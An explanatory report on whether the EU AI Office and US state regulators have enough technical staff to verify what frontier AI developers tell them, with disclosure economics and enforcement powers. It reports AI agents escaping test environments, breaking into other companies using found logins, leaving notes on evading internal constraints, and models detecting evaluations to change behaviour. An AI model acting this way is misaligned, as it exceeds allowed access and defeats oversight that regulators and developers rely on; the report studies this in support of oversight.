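# Can regulators vet answers from AI developers when agencies lack technical staff?

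## Who questions AI developers, and how many technical staff do they have?

A small number of companies train the most capable AI models, and governments have begun to formally ask them what went wrong in an incident, how they tested a model, and whether its protections work. In the European Union, these questions come from the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, examine models and impose fines under the EU's AI Act. In the United States, they come mostly from state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, and a new office in New York will join them in January 2027. The companies have the models and the test records, and they employ most of the experts. An agency needs people who can check whether an answer is complete, but for most agencies it is hard to find out how many such people there are.

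An example shows why they matter. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed on 31 July 2026 that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, as McNeil reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed a similar case days before. Both companies had told the Commission before they went public, and a Commission official, whose remarks to Reuters the Financial Express carried, said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". Suppose it did, and a Commission lawyer wrote to ask how Anthropic knew that there were only three cases. And suppose the company replied that it had searched the records of its cybersecurity tests and found no others. (Both letters are invented.)

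Nothing in that reply looks wrong. The lawyer can check that it arrived on time, that somebody with authority signed it and that it matches what the company told the press. But its value depends on details it leaves out: which tests the company searched, what signs of a break-in it looked for, and whether the records captured every command the models ran. A search for the wrong signs would find nothing even if a break-in had happened. To judge the answer, somebody who knows what a break-in would look like has to open the records or run the test again.

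### The terms

The test in this example is an *evaluation*, which means any test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A *run log* is the stored record of what the model did in one test or task. A *safeguard* is a measure meant to stop a model from causing harm, such as a filter, a monitor or an isolated test environment. In OpenAI's case, the models got out of an isolated test environment. Large developers also publish a *safety framework*, in which they describe how they measure and limit severe risks. New York requires the framework to cover, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risks, decides to release a model and responds to incidents.

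Which developers have to answer depends on the law. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review. EU law assigns duties according to the type of model a company makes. A *general-purpose AI model* can do many kinds of task. Makers of the most capable ones, called models "with systemic risk", have extra duties concerning large-scale harm.

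Economists and lawyers call the agency's predicament *information asymmetry*, meaning that one side knows facts that the other needs and cannot easily obtain. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how regulators and AI companies work together, uses the term for uneven understanding as well as uneven access. This broader definition is more useful here because an agency that receives every run log but has nobody who can read them is hardly better off than before.

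### Who counts as technical staff

Press reports tend to give one number for an agency's "enforcers" or "AI staff", which combines people who do very different work. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment call from July, describes their roles separately. Technology specialists build and run evaluations. Legal officers look for and investigate breaches of the AI Act. Operations specialists track correspondence with each company and flag inconsistencies and missed deadlines, while paralegals organise evidence and manage files.

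All of them may work on the same case. In a separate vacancy notice for a legal officer in the Office's compliance unit, the European Commission (2026) described investigations by "multidisciplinary case teams". It asked for a law degree and two or three years' work in fields such as competition or product safety law. Applicants must know the legal problems that AI raises but need not be able to test a model, which is reasonable as long as somebody else on the team can.

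### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is the only enforcing agency with published staffing figures good enough to analyse. In a parliamentary reply in spring 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. On 30 July, a Commission official quoted by Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* gave more exact figures of 145 staff in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The remaining staff, about half the Office, work in four units that deal with robotics, innovation policy, health and "societal good", according to the European Commission's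 *European AI Office* page.

Two other numbers have caused confusion. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 as the size of the unit that evaluates models. This is almost certainly the AI safety unit, for which the official gave a figure of 38 two days later. Nobody has explained the difference, but staff turnover could account for it. Then, on 31 July, McNeil reported that the EU was expanding the Office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin to monitor AI companies. The Financial Express restated this as 38 people whom the EU had already added.

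It had not added them. Soares had reported the day before that the 38 were posts the Commission had proposed and that they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. So the 36 and the 38 do not overlap: the 36 were people already at work in July, and the 38 were a request for money. (That the safety unit also had 38 members seems to be a coincidence, and an unhelpful one.)

The request dates from November 2025, when the Commission proposed amending the AI Act so that the Office would also supervise some AI *systems*, meaning finished products. It would cover systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. In the proposal's financial statement, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission estimated that the new work would require 53 full-time posts. The Office could fill 15 by moving its own people, some of them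 chosen for their legal and procedural expertise. The other 38 would be new posts, all for external staff such as contract agents. The whole package would cost about €7.7 million in 2027. The Commission wrote that existing staff levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision".

The case for the 38 posts thus rested on extra work with products, so they can't be read as doubling the team that tests models. Some of the new people may well end up testing models, though. The July recruitment call, probably for much the same posts, is for about 40 contract agents over 2027, again if the budget allows. It covers both the compliance unit and the safety unit, and the first task it lists for technology specialists is to develop and carry out evaluations of general-purpose models. But the Commission has not divided the 40 among its four job profiles, and the other three are for lawyers,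 organisers and paralegals.

The Commission has not published how many people at the Office can currently run an evaluation, so outsiders can only estimate a range. A majority of the safety unit's roughly 40 staff have technical backgrounds, which means at least 20 people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, reported that two recruitment rounds in 2024 had brought in 27 technology specialists, without a breakdown by unit. It named a researcher from the University of Oxford and recruits from Google and Britain's AI Security Institute among the safety unit's staff, so at least some of them come from places where people run evaluations. This evidence is consistent with 20 to 40 people who can run one. The lower end is the safer guess, since a background in cybersecurity is not the same as experience in testing language models.

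Opinions differ on whether this is enough, and the answer depends largely on how many companies the Office tries to watch. By mid-September 2025, according to Transformer, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. If the safety unit's 38 members were spread evenly, each company would get fewer than two. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an advocacy group, counted only about 35 people on enforcement and told Soares that the Office should concentrate them on the few developers with the most capable models rather than spread them evenly. Others want a larger Office. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 for at least 200 staff in the compliance and safety units alone, which now have 72 between them. The policy group Pour Demain, whose report Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites, recommended at least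 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. By comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute, which enforces no law, had about 90 technical staff in August 2025.

Transformer reported that the Office has €46.5 million in funding, a figure from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, but did not say what period it covers or how much of it pays for supervision.

The Office also has scientific help that does not appear in these headcounts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a press release of 31 July 2026, describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which had only recently met for the first time and will advise both the Office and national authorities. The same release announced a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety, verification and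 control of AI systems. Applications for that post had closed in December 2024, so the Office prepared for more than a year without its senior scientist. The panel's members are advisers, so an agency cannot assign them run logs to review at short notice, as it could its own employees.

### National authorities in the EU

Each EU country also has its own authorities under the AI Act, and the suspicion that regulators lack technical staff seems better founded for them. Landa-Oregi and colleagues, who work at a Luxembourg research institute that assesses AI systems, write that these authorities have "limited to no technical expertise in AI assessment depending on the country". The remark draws on their dealings with industry partners, and they did not survey all 27 countries. The Commission has made a similar point. In the November 2025 statement, it cited member states' difficulty in finding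 specialists for their authorities as a reason to move some of the work to Brussels. In July 2026 it was still reminding governments that enforcement depends on authorities which are "properly designated and adequately resourced". There is no public headcount for the EU as a whole.

Weak national authorities leave a gap in the supervision of AI generally, but they matter less for questions to frontier developers. They enforce the rules for most AI products, such as a hiring tool that a firm builds on another company's model. The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models and for products that a developer builds on its own model, so it would be the one to write to Anthropic about an escaped model.

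### New York

New York has divided the work between a very new office and the attorney general. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) sits in the state's Department of Financial Services. From 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect, it will register large developers and receive their incident reports and quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk. The attorney general can then sue for penalties.

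DIGIT hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September 2026 as deputy director for the RAISE Act. The New York radio station WRFA reported that more staff would follow in the coming weeks and months. Gilman had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, which sells security and compliance services for AI, according to the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua. His legal background suits the job of setting up a reporting regime. Financial services department staff with expertise in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, but the state has not said how many of them there are or whether any have tested a frontier model.

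The state budget sets aside $10.4 million to carry out the RAISE Act, covering both IT systems and the team. That could pay for a couple of dozen engineers for a year, or for a registration portal and a handful of lawyers. State officials have not published how the money will be split or the final size of the office. A new research centre at Binghamton University may do some of the testing. It is to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

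On 17 November 2026, the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate team called the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, or ASSET Unit. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and appears to be the first state enforcement team in the country devoted solely to AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). James also wants the unit to supply technical expertise to investigations across the office. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) stresses this role in its advice to businesses. In late November, however, the office was looking for attorneys, according to Legal 500. It may hire technologists later, or the unit may borrow them from the office's Bureau of Internet and Technology, with which it will work closely. James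 has published no headcount or budget for the unit.

### California, Illinois and the other states

California's frontier law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, so the state has had more time to prepare than New York. In November 2025 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). In February 2026 he told Reuters, in an interview carried by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, about a programme on AI oversight, accountability and regulation that would build up expertise inside the office. These are the right sort of people to look for, and "investigative technologist" fits the job better than anything in New York's announcements. But Bonta gave no number beyond the single expert, and the office has not published how many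 it has since hired.

Illinois's frontier AI law takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles California's but adds independent audits, so outside firms would do part of the checking. There is no public figure for how many technical staff will enforce it.

Most states have no frontier AI law, but their attorneys general can still question AI developers. According to Legal 500, they have generally relied on broad consumer protection laws in AI cases. Many have sued over harmful chatbot conversations, and a few have brought or are considering cases over AI agents that broke into other companies' websites. Alabama's attorney general, for example, can therefore begin an investigation without employing any AI specialists. No public figure exists for how many such specialists Alabama or most other states employ. Thirteen new attorneys general take office in January 2027, so some of these offices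 will have new leadership as the work increases.

The states do share a forum. In November 2025 the Attorney General Alliance, an association of attorneys general, set up a bipartisan AI task force under the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah. It works "in partnership with major AI developers such as OpenAI and Microsoft", according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026). An office without specialists can learn a good deal there, but it can hardly use the forum to check what OpenAI says about itself.

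### The figures side by side

| Agency | Hold over frontier developers | People who can run an evaluation | Budget | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines since August 2026 | No official count; probably 20 to 40, mostly in a safety unit of 38 | €46.5 million reported, period unclear | Staff July 2026 (Soares); budget autumn 2025 (Transformer) |
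| EU national authorities | Enforce rules for other AI products, not for the models | No EU-wide count; few or none in some countries | No overall figure | September 2026 (Landa-Oregi and colleagues) |
| New York, DIGIT | Registration and incident reports from January 2027 | No figure; first full-time hire has a legal background | $10.4 million, including IT | September 2026 (WRFA, Finance.ua) |
| New York attorney general, ASSET Unit | Can seek RAISE Act penalties from January 2027 | No figure; recruiting attorneys | Not public | November 2026 (Legal 500) |
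| California attorney general | Enforces SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No figure; planned one AI expert and some "investigative technologists" | Not public | November 2025 (Jenner & Block) |
| Illinois | Frontier law from the start of 2027 | No figure | Not public | None |
| Alabama and most other states | General consumer protection law | No figure | Not public | None |

An agency with an empty cell may still have technical staff. California may have hired several good technologists since February without announcing it, and New York's financial regulator has its own cybersecurity staff. But agencies that recruit well usually publicize it, and the states that have announced AI teams have said far more about lawyers, programmes and portals than about people who can test a model.

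The claim that agencies lack technical staff is literally false of the AI Office, which has a few dozen technical people. That is enough to examine one company's answer closely, but probably too few to do so for several companies at once. The claim is plausible for the American states, though nobody outside those offices can confirm it. It is probably true of some national authorities in Europe, but they don't question the makers of the models. Developers must start sending incident reports to New York on 1 January 2027, and neither of the state's two new offices has yet named anyone whose job is to test whether such reports are right.

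## How can an answer mislead an agency that cannot test it?

Suppose one of a developer's models breaks out of a test, and the developer writes to an agency: "Our model left the test environment once, on 9 July. The filter that should have stopped it blocks 98% of such attempts. We consider our safeguards adequate. From now on a member of staff will watch every test of this kind." The four sentences contain a recorded fact, a measurement, a judgement and a promise. Each could be true and still mislead the agency, and each needs a different kind of check.

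### Checking a fact, a measurement, a judgement and a promise

A recorded fact is the easiest to check because someone else often has a record of the same event. The OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment in July 2026 then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. In its interim technical report, Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Fifteen state attorneys general repeated the figure in a letter to OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). An agency could compare the victim's count with the developer's run logs without knowing much about language models. The word "once" in the invented letter is harder to check because its accuracy, like that of Anthropic's count of three, depends on how thoroughly the company searched the logs of its other tests.

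A block rate such as "98%" depends on what the testers tried, which version of the model they used, which filters were on and what they counted as a block. A lawyer can ask for these details, but judging whether the test conditions were sensible takes someone who has run such tests. Confirming the number requires rerunning at least part of the test.

Two competent people with the same evidence may disagree about whether safeguards are "adequate", so an agency cannot settle the question from records. It can check that the company followed its own procedure and that the right people signed off. To conclude that the company's judgement is wrong, the agency needs either its own expert who has seen the same evidence or a published standard that the company must meet.

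An agency can't check a company's promise on the day it is made, but it can later compare the promise with what the company did, if the wording is precise enough. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promises in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, not to release a model it rates as "high" risk, in cybersecurity for example, without first putting safeguards in place. This is harder to verify than it sounds, because the rating is OpenAI's own judgement and somebody has to decide which safeguards the promise covers. Whether a company has kept such a promise matters legally in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and bars them from making misleading statements about whether they do, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

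### Misleading with a true answer

Accounting researchers call a statement a "half-truth" when it is true but misleading given what the speaker knows and withholds, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business article on work by Anne Beyer and Ronald Dye. The invented letter leaves room for a half-truth in several places.

A developer can mislead an agency by defining the event narrowly. If "left the test environment" covers only escapes that ended in another company's network, the developer need not count a model that reached the internet and did nothing there. The reports about OpenAI describe many borderline events. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, the attorneys general cited four logins that the agent found online and used to get into four other services. They also cited notes that an agent had apparently left for later versions of itself on how to get free of OpenAI's internal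 constraints, and earlier tests that ran with monitoring systems disconnected. A developer could honestly count all this as one incident or several. The attorneys general avoided this ambiguity by listing most of the events separately when they told OpenAI which records to keep. They also asked about unauthorised access to "any computer, computer system, database, network, or electronic service". Legal definitions can be even narrower. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, which according to Nolan means incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so a company could truthfully report no catastrophe in a year with many break-ins.

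A developer can also choose a favourable denominator. A filter that blocks 98% of attacks fails in 2% of them. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one in 50 gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 63.6%, and after 149 attacks it passes 95%. The developer can quote the 2% and a critic the 63.6%, and both are right, but the 2% doesn't account for an attacker who keeps trying. The developer could shrink its figure further by counting all requests instead of only attacks. If one request in a thousand is an attack, the filter fails in 0.002% of requests.

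The calculation makes a big assumption, that each attempt is independent. The filter may instead miss the same 2% of methods every time and always block the rest, in which case repeating one method 50 times gains the attacker nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal may get through much sooner than calculated. An agency therefore has to ask how the failures are spread as well as how many there were, especially for AI agents that can take thousands of actions in a single break-in.

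Weak testing produces good numbers even when nobody manipulates them. In a test of only 50 attempts, the same filter has a 36.4% chance of letting nothing through, and its developer could then truthfully report no failures. At the usual 95% confidence, that result shows only that the true failure rate is below about 5.8%. Testers with little time or skill will also find few failures, however many attempts they make. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the results hold outside the test.

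Sometimes the number belongs to a different version of the model. Developers often test an earlier version than the one they release, and a model with its filters switched off is in effect a different product. In the July test, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol together with an unreleased model and switched off the automatic filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking. A true statement about how well those filters work for GPT-5.6 Sol's customers would therefore have nothing to do with the escape. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model and the software around it.

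Redaction is hard to judge because companies often have good reasons for it. A report on how testers got a model to help with a weapon is dangerous to publish, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential. But a redaction can also hide a failed test. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, Kevin Smith cites research showing that firms frequently redact the contracts they have to file with the US securities regulator. Redaction is therefore common even where disclosure rules are old and strict, though that doesn't make it dishonest. An agency that can demand the full text can check whether a redaction is justified, which it can't do from the published version alone.

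An accurate answer may be useless if it arrives late. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and the run logs may be gone if nobody told the company to keep them. This is presumably why the attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records before they asked it any questions. Companies can also gain by waiting. Smith lists a model by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer in which a firm that expects other news to come out soon has a reason to hold its own back. A developer that knows an outside report on its incident is due next month may prefer to read it before answering.

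Finally, a developer can send everything, so that the agency has the bad result but nobody there finds it. According to the letter from the Iowa Attorney General and the other states, four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters that its evaluations generate so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. If OpenAI's own staff can't always follow the data, a state office without specialists has little chance. In the letter, the states told the company to preserve "all materials relating in any way" to ten subjects and to the staff who knew about them. If the states later demand those materials in the same words, their own request will produce more than they can review.

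A huge or difficult set of documents may even be the honest choice. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* models a manager who has to disclose news but can choose how informative and complex the disclosure is. In the model, more informative disclosures have to be more complex, and only sophisticated readers understand the complex ones. An agency without technical staff faces this tradeoff whenever it asks a question, because it can't read the full record and the summary it can read is less informative.

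### When silence is bad news

When a developer leaves something out, an agency has to decide what to conclude from the omission. Economists have worked on this problem since about 1980. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into two groups. In one, others can verify what the speaker says, so the speaker can withhold information but can't lie, and in the other, nobody can verify it.

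Grossman (1981) used boxes of apples to explain verifiable statements in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are in it. The seller can't lie about the number because the buyer will count them. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so states the exact number.

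In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party gives a decision-maker selected facts. One of his examples was a regulated firm and its regulator. To apply the argument to AI, suppose that a safeguard's true failure rate is 0, 10 or 20%, all equally likely, and that the agency knows the developer has measured it. A developer with a rate of 0% will disclose it. If developers with higher rates stay silent, the agency will assume the average of 10 and 20%, which is 15%, so a developer with a rate of 10% will disclose it too. Only a developer with a rate of 20% will then stay silent, so the agency can infer its rate.

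In Milgrom's proof, a firm can always reveal the truth, so it will never accept a belief about it that is worse than the truth. But a rational reader's beliefs must be right on average. If none are too harsh, none can be too generous, so the reader judges every firm accurately.

For this to work, the reader has to be able to check what the firm says and notice what is missing, and an agency without technical staff can do neither reliably. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know". Grossman saw that a buyer's lack of expertise limits what a seller can prove. A doctor can easily prove which medical school he attended, but he might have to teach a patient four years of medicine before he could explain his research on ulcers. For products whose quality is too hard to describe or verify, Grossman suggested a warranty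 against something the buyer can see, such as a car breaking down. The equivalent for AI would be for the developer to pay whenever its safeguard visibly fails. That could work for small failures but would offer little protection against catastrophic ones.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only k of the seller's N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the seller always reports the k most favourable. So if a developer has run 200 tests and the agency has time to read only ten, the agency should expect to see the ten best. It can infer that none of the other 190 went better than the worst of those ten, but not how much worse they went. The agency would do better to pick the ten itself.

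### When the developer may not have measured

Milgrom left to others the case where the reader may not know how much data the firm has. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news even when releasing it would not hurt the firm's earnings. As Smith explains the model, a manager sometimes has no information and cannot prove that he has none. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for managers with no information.

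Take the three failure rates again, but suppose the developer has measured its own with a probability of only one half. A developer that has not measured has to stay silent. One that measured 0% or 10% discloses the result. One that measured 20% can now hide. When the agency hears nothing, there are two possible explanations:

- The developer never measured. This has a probability of 1/2, and the average failure rate in this group is 10%.
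- The developer measured 20% and kept quiet. This has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

The agency's best estimate is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

(1/2 × 10% + 1/6 × 20%) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6) = 12.5%

A developer that measured 10% still benefits from disclosing it, because 10% looks better than the 12.5% the agency assumes for silent developers. A developer that measured 20% stays silent, and the agency assumes 12.5% for it too. As a result, the agency thinks slightly worse of the developers that never measured than it should. One silent developer in four is hiding a bad result, so if the agency accused all of them of concealment, it would be wrong three times out of four.

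The bad developer gains more from silence when it is more plausible that it never measured its failure rate. If nine in ten developers measured theirs, an agency would infer a rate of 17.5% from silence. If only one in ten did, the agency would infer 10.4%, barely higher than its estimate with no information.

A duty to measure solves this problem, but a duty to disclose doesn't, because the developer can reply that it has no figure. If every developer must have a number, only the one with 20% has a reason to withhold it. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, give another reason to treat the two duties separately. In their model, firms find out more about the risks of their products when they are free to keep bad news to themselves, so a law that only requires disclosure can leave everybody, including the firm, knowing less. However, a developer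 can satisfy a duty to measure with 50 easy attempts.

Real managers seem to be more forthcoming than the models predict. Smith notes that they often volunteer bad news, and cites a study which found that the standard models can't explain how often. They may do so to protect their reputation or because they fear lawsuits. Anthropic's announcement that its AI models had hacked into three organisations looks like an example of volunteering bad news. OpenAI's disclosure is a weaker example because, according to the attorneys general, Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

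### Statements that nobody can verify

The apple argument does not help with "we consider our safeguards adequate", because there is nothing to count. Economists call such statements cheap talk. They carry no information when, for example, the speaker wants the same decision whatever the truth is (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Cheap Talk* lecture slides, 2024). A developer that faces a fine will always want the agency to find no breach, so it would call its safeguards adequate whether or not they were.

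Often, though, the two sides want partly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the speaker then reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and that the listener tends to learn more when their interests are closer. Suppose, for example, that any failure rate from 0 to 20% is equally likely, and that the developer wants the agency to believe a figure two points below the true one. The developer can credibly convey only whether the rate is "low" (under 14%) or "high" (above 14%). The agency takes "low" to mean 7% and "high" to mean 17%, the middle of each range. A developer whose rate is exactly 14% wants the agency to believe 12%, which is equally far from 7% and 17%, so it has no reason to prefer either word. If the boundary were lower, some developers with "high" rates would say "low", and the agency would stop believing them. If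 the developer wanted the agency to believe a figure five or more points too low, the agency would learn nothing from either word.

Developers share some interests with regulators, such as preventing models from escaping or hacking a business partner. An engineer's opinion that a fix is adequate therefore has some value when the company and the agency are working together to close a security hole, but much less in a letter written to avoid a penalty.

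### When the developer does not know

A wrong answer need not be slanted, since the developer may not know the right one. The attorneys general left both possibilities open when they wrote of OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe. By their account, the agent's intrusion lasted several days, and OpenAI did not know that it had escaped. If an agency had asked during those days whether any model had left its test environment, OpenAI could have said no in good faith. (The letter relies on press reports and what the companies published, so it adds no evidence of its own.)

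Employees may not even know what their own company has promised. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete in 2025 that information about safety procedures was "very siloed", and that they "could never really tell what we had promised" or whether the company had done it. This is one anonymous person's account, but the problem is an ordinary one in a fast-growing company. If nobody there has a full list of commitments, a company lawyer could mistakenly assure an agency, in good faith, that the company had kept them all.

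A company's measurements can also be wrong because of how its models behave during testing. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of overseeing AI, from court rulings on sentencing software to frontier developers' voluntary commitments. The workings of the sentencing software are a trade secret, so forcing the company to disclose them would largely solve the problem. Recent frontier models, however, can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Volkswagen programmed its cars to do this, whereas an AI developer may itself be deceived by its model. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and training logs would not fix this. The paper's broader pattern rests on one person's ratings of six cases, and Rost presents it as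 a hypothesis.

This is worse for an agency than an ordinary measurement error. If the agency repeats the developer's test, the model may recognise it again and produce the same reassuring number. Logs of the model's behaviour in ordinary use would be better evidence, because ordinary use gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

To tell whether an answer is slanted or just ignorant, an agency needs to know what the company's staff knew when they wrote it. That evidence is in emails and meeting notes, which lawyers are good at reading, and reviewing it doesn't require running a model. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep its records of when it learned of the intrusion, of its internal reviews, and of any concerns staff had raised about safeguards for testing.

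### Disputes over OpenAI's safety statements

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety testing from months to days. When Obsolete asked for comment, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated framework and said its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous". The spokesperson also suggested that the reports of reduced testing were not "very fair". At about the same time, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without publishing a safety report.

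The newspaper had made a factual claim that company records could confirm or refute, and OpenAI replied with a judgement. Both may be right, because a company that automates its tests could do in days what used to take months, and do it better. But a company can say "really rigorous" whether or not it is true, so a table of testing hours for each model would have settled more.

A dispute in February 2026 concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity risk. But OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that level. It could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards for high cybersecurity risk as a precaution.

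The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had left out some safeguards. According to Nolan, at that level OpenAI's framework also requires protections against the model itself, in case it deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these in place before the release. If the group was right, OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore probably SB 53.

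OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the framework required the extra protections only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts had confirmed the finding. The company also acknowledged that it used proxies because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

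Critics disagreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

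An agency could settle some of this without technical staff. It could check records of which protections were running on the day of release, read the framework to see what it required, and read internal messages from before the release to see how OpenAI had understood it. The autonomy finding is much harder to check. OpenAI also seems to have treated two similar uncertainties differently. It could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, so it applied the safeguards. On autonomy it had only indirect tests, and it treated the lack of a positive result as enough reason to leave the protections out. There may be a good explanation, such as scores far below any worrying level. To find out, an agency would need the scores and someone who could judge whether the indirect tests measured the right thing.

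The evidence that OpenAI slanted these statements on purpose is weak. Neither dispute produced an internal document showing that someone approved a statement knowing it was misleading. The Midas Project relied on a contested reading of public documents. A company that explains an ambiguous rule in its own favour when the rule matters may be acting in bad faith, or it may just have drafted the rule badly. OpenAI made these statements to the public and the press, so they are only indirect evidence of how it would answer a formal question from an agency, and even weaker evidence of how other developers would.

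But the lack of proof of deceit is not very reassuring, because hardly anyone outside the companies has been in a position to find any. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they have an interest in more audits, but no obvious reason to understate what audits can do. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, filed in November 2026, may bring out more internal records. Until then, ignorance and imprecise wording explain the known cases at least as well as deceit does.

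## What can an agency compel, and what does a misleading answer cost?

To get the whole truth from a developer, an agency needs the right to see the records behind its answers and a penalty large enough to deter misleading ones. The European Commission has both, at least on paper. It can demand records, test a model itself, and fine a large developer hundreds of millions of euros for a misleading answer. US states can question a company's staff under oath, which the Commission mostly can't, but the penalties in their new AI laws are tiny for companies this large.

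### Requests for information in the EU

In the invented exchange, Anthropic tells a Commission lawyer that it searched its test records and found only three break-ins. If she wants more, she can send a formal request for information. The current text of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, lets her ask for the documentation that model makers have to draw up, plus "any additional information" necessary to assess whether the company complies with the Act. She could therefore demand the list of tests the company searched, the signs of a break-in it looked for and the run logs. Her request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines. Anthropic's lawyers may write the reply, but the company remains responsible if it is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

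The main limit is that the information requested must be "necessary", so the lawyer has to connect her question to a duty under the Act. This is easy for a question about an escaped model, because makers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce large-scale risks. A general question about the company's research plans would be harder to justify.

A developer that ignores the request or misleads the Commission, deliberately or through negligence, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the same ceiling for breaking the Act's main rules on models. Article 101 has no lower tier for information failures. The ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million that Lawfare reported for them comes from Article 99(5), which applies to finished AI products, as a law-firm commentary on Mondaq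 explains.

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an online FAQ from the European Commission, describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first tool of choice, with formal powers kept for cases where those are not sufficient. This is sensible for a small office, since engineers will probably explain more in a meeting than in a letter that lawyers have checked. But Article 101 mentions misleading information in the same clause as requests under Article 91, so a misleading remark in an informal meeting may carry no fine. If an answer matters, the Office should ask for it again in writing.

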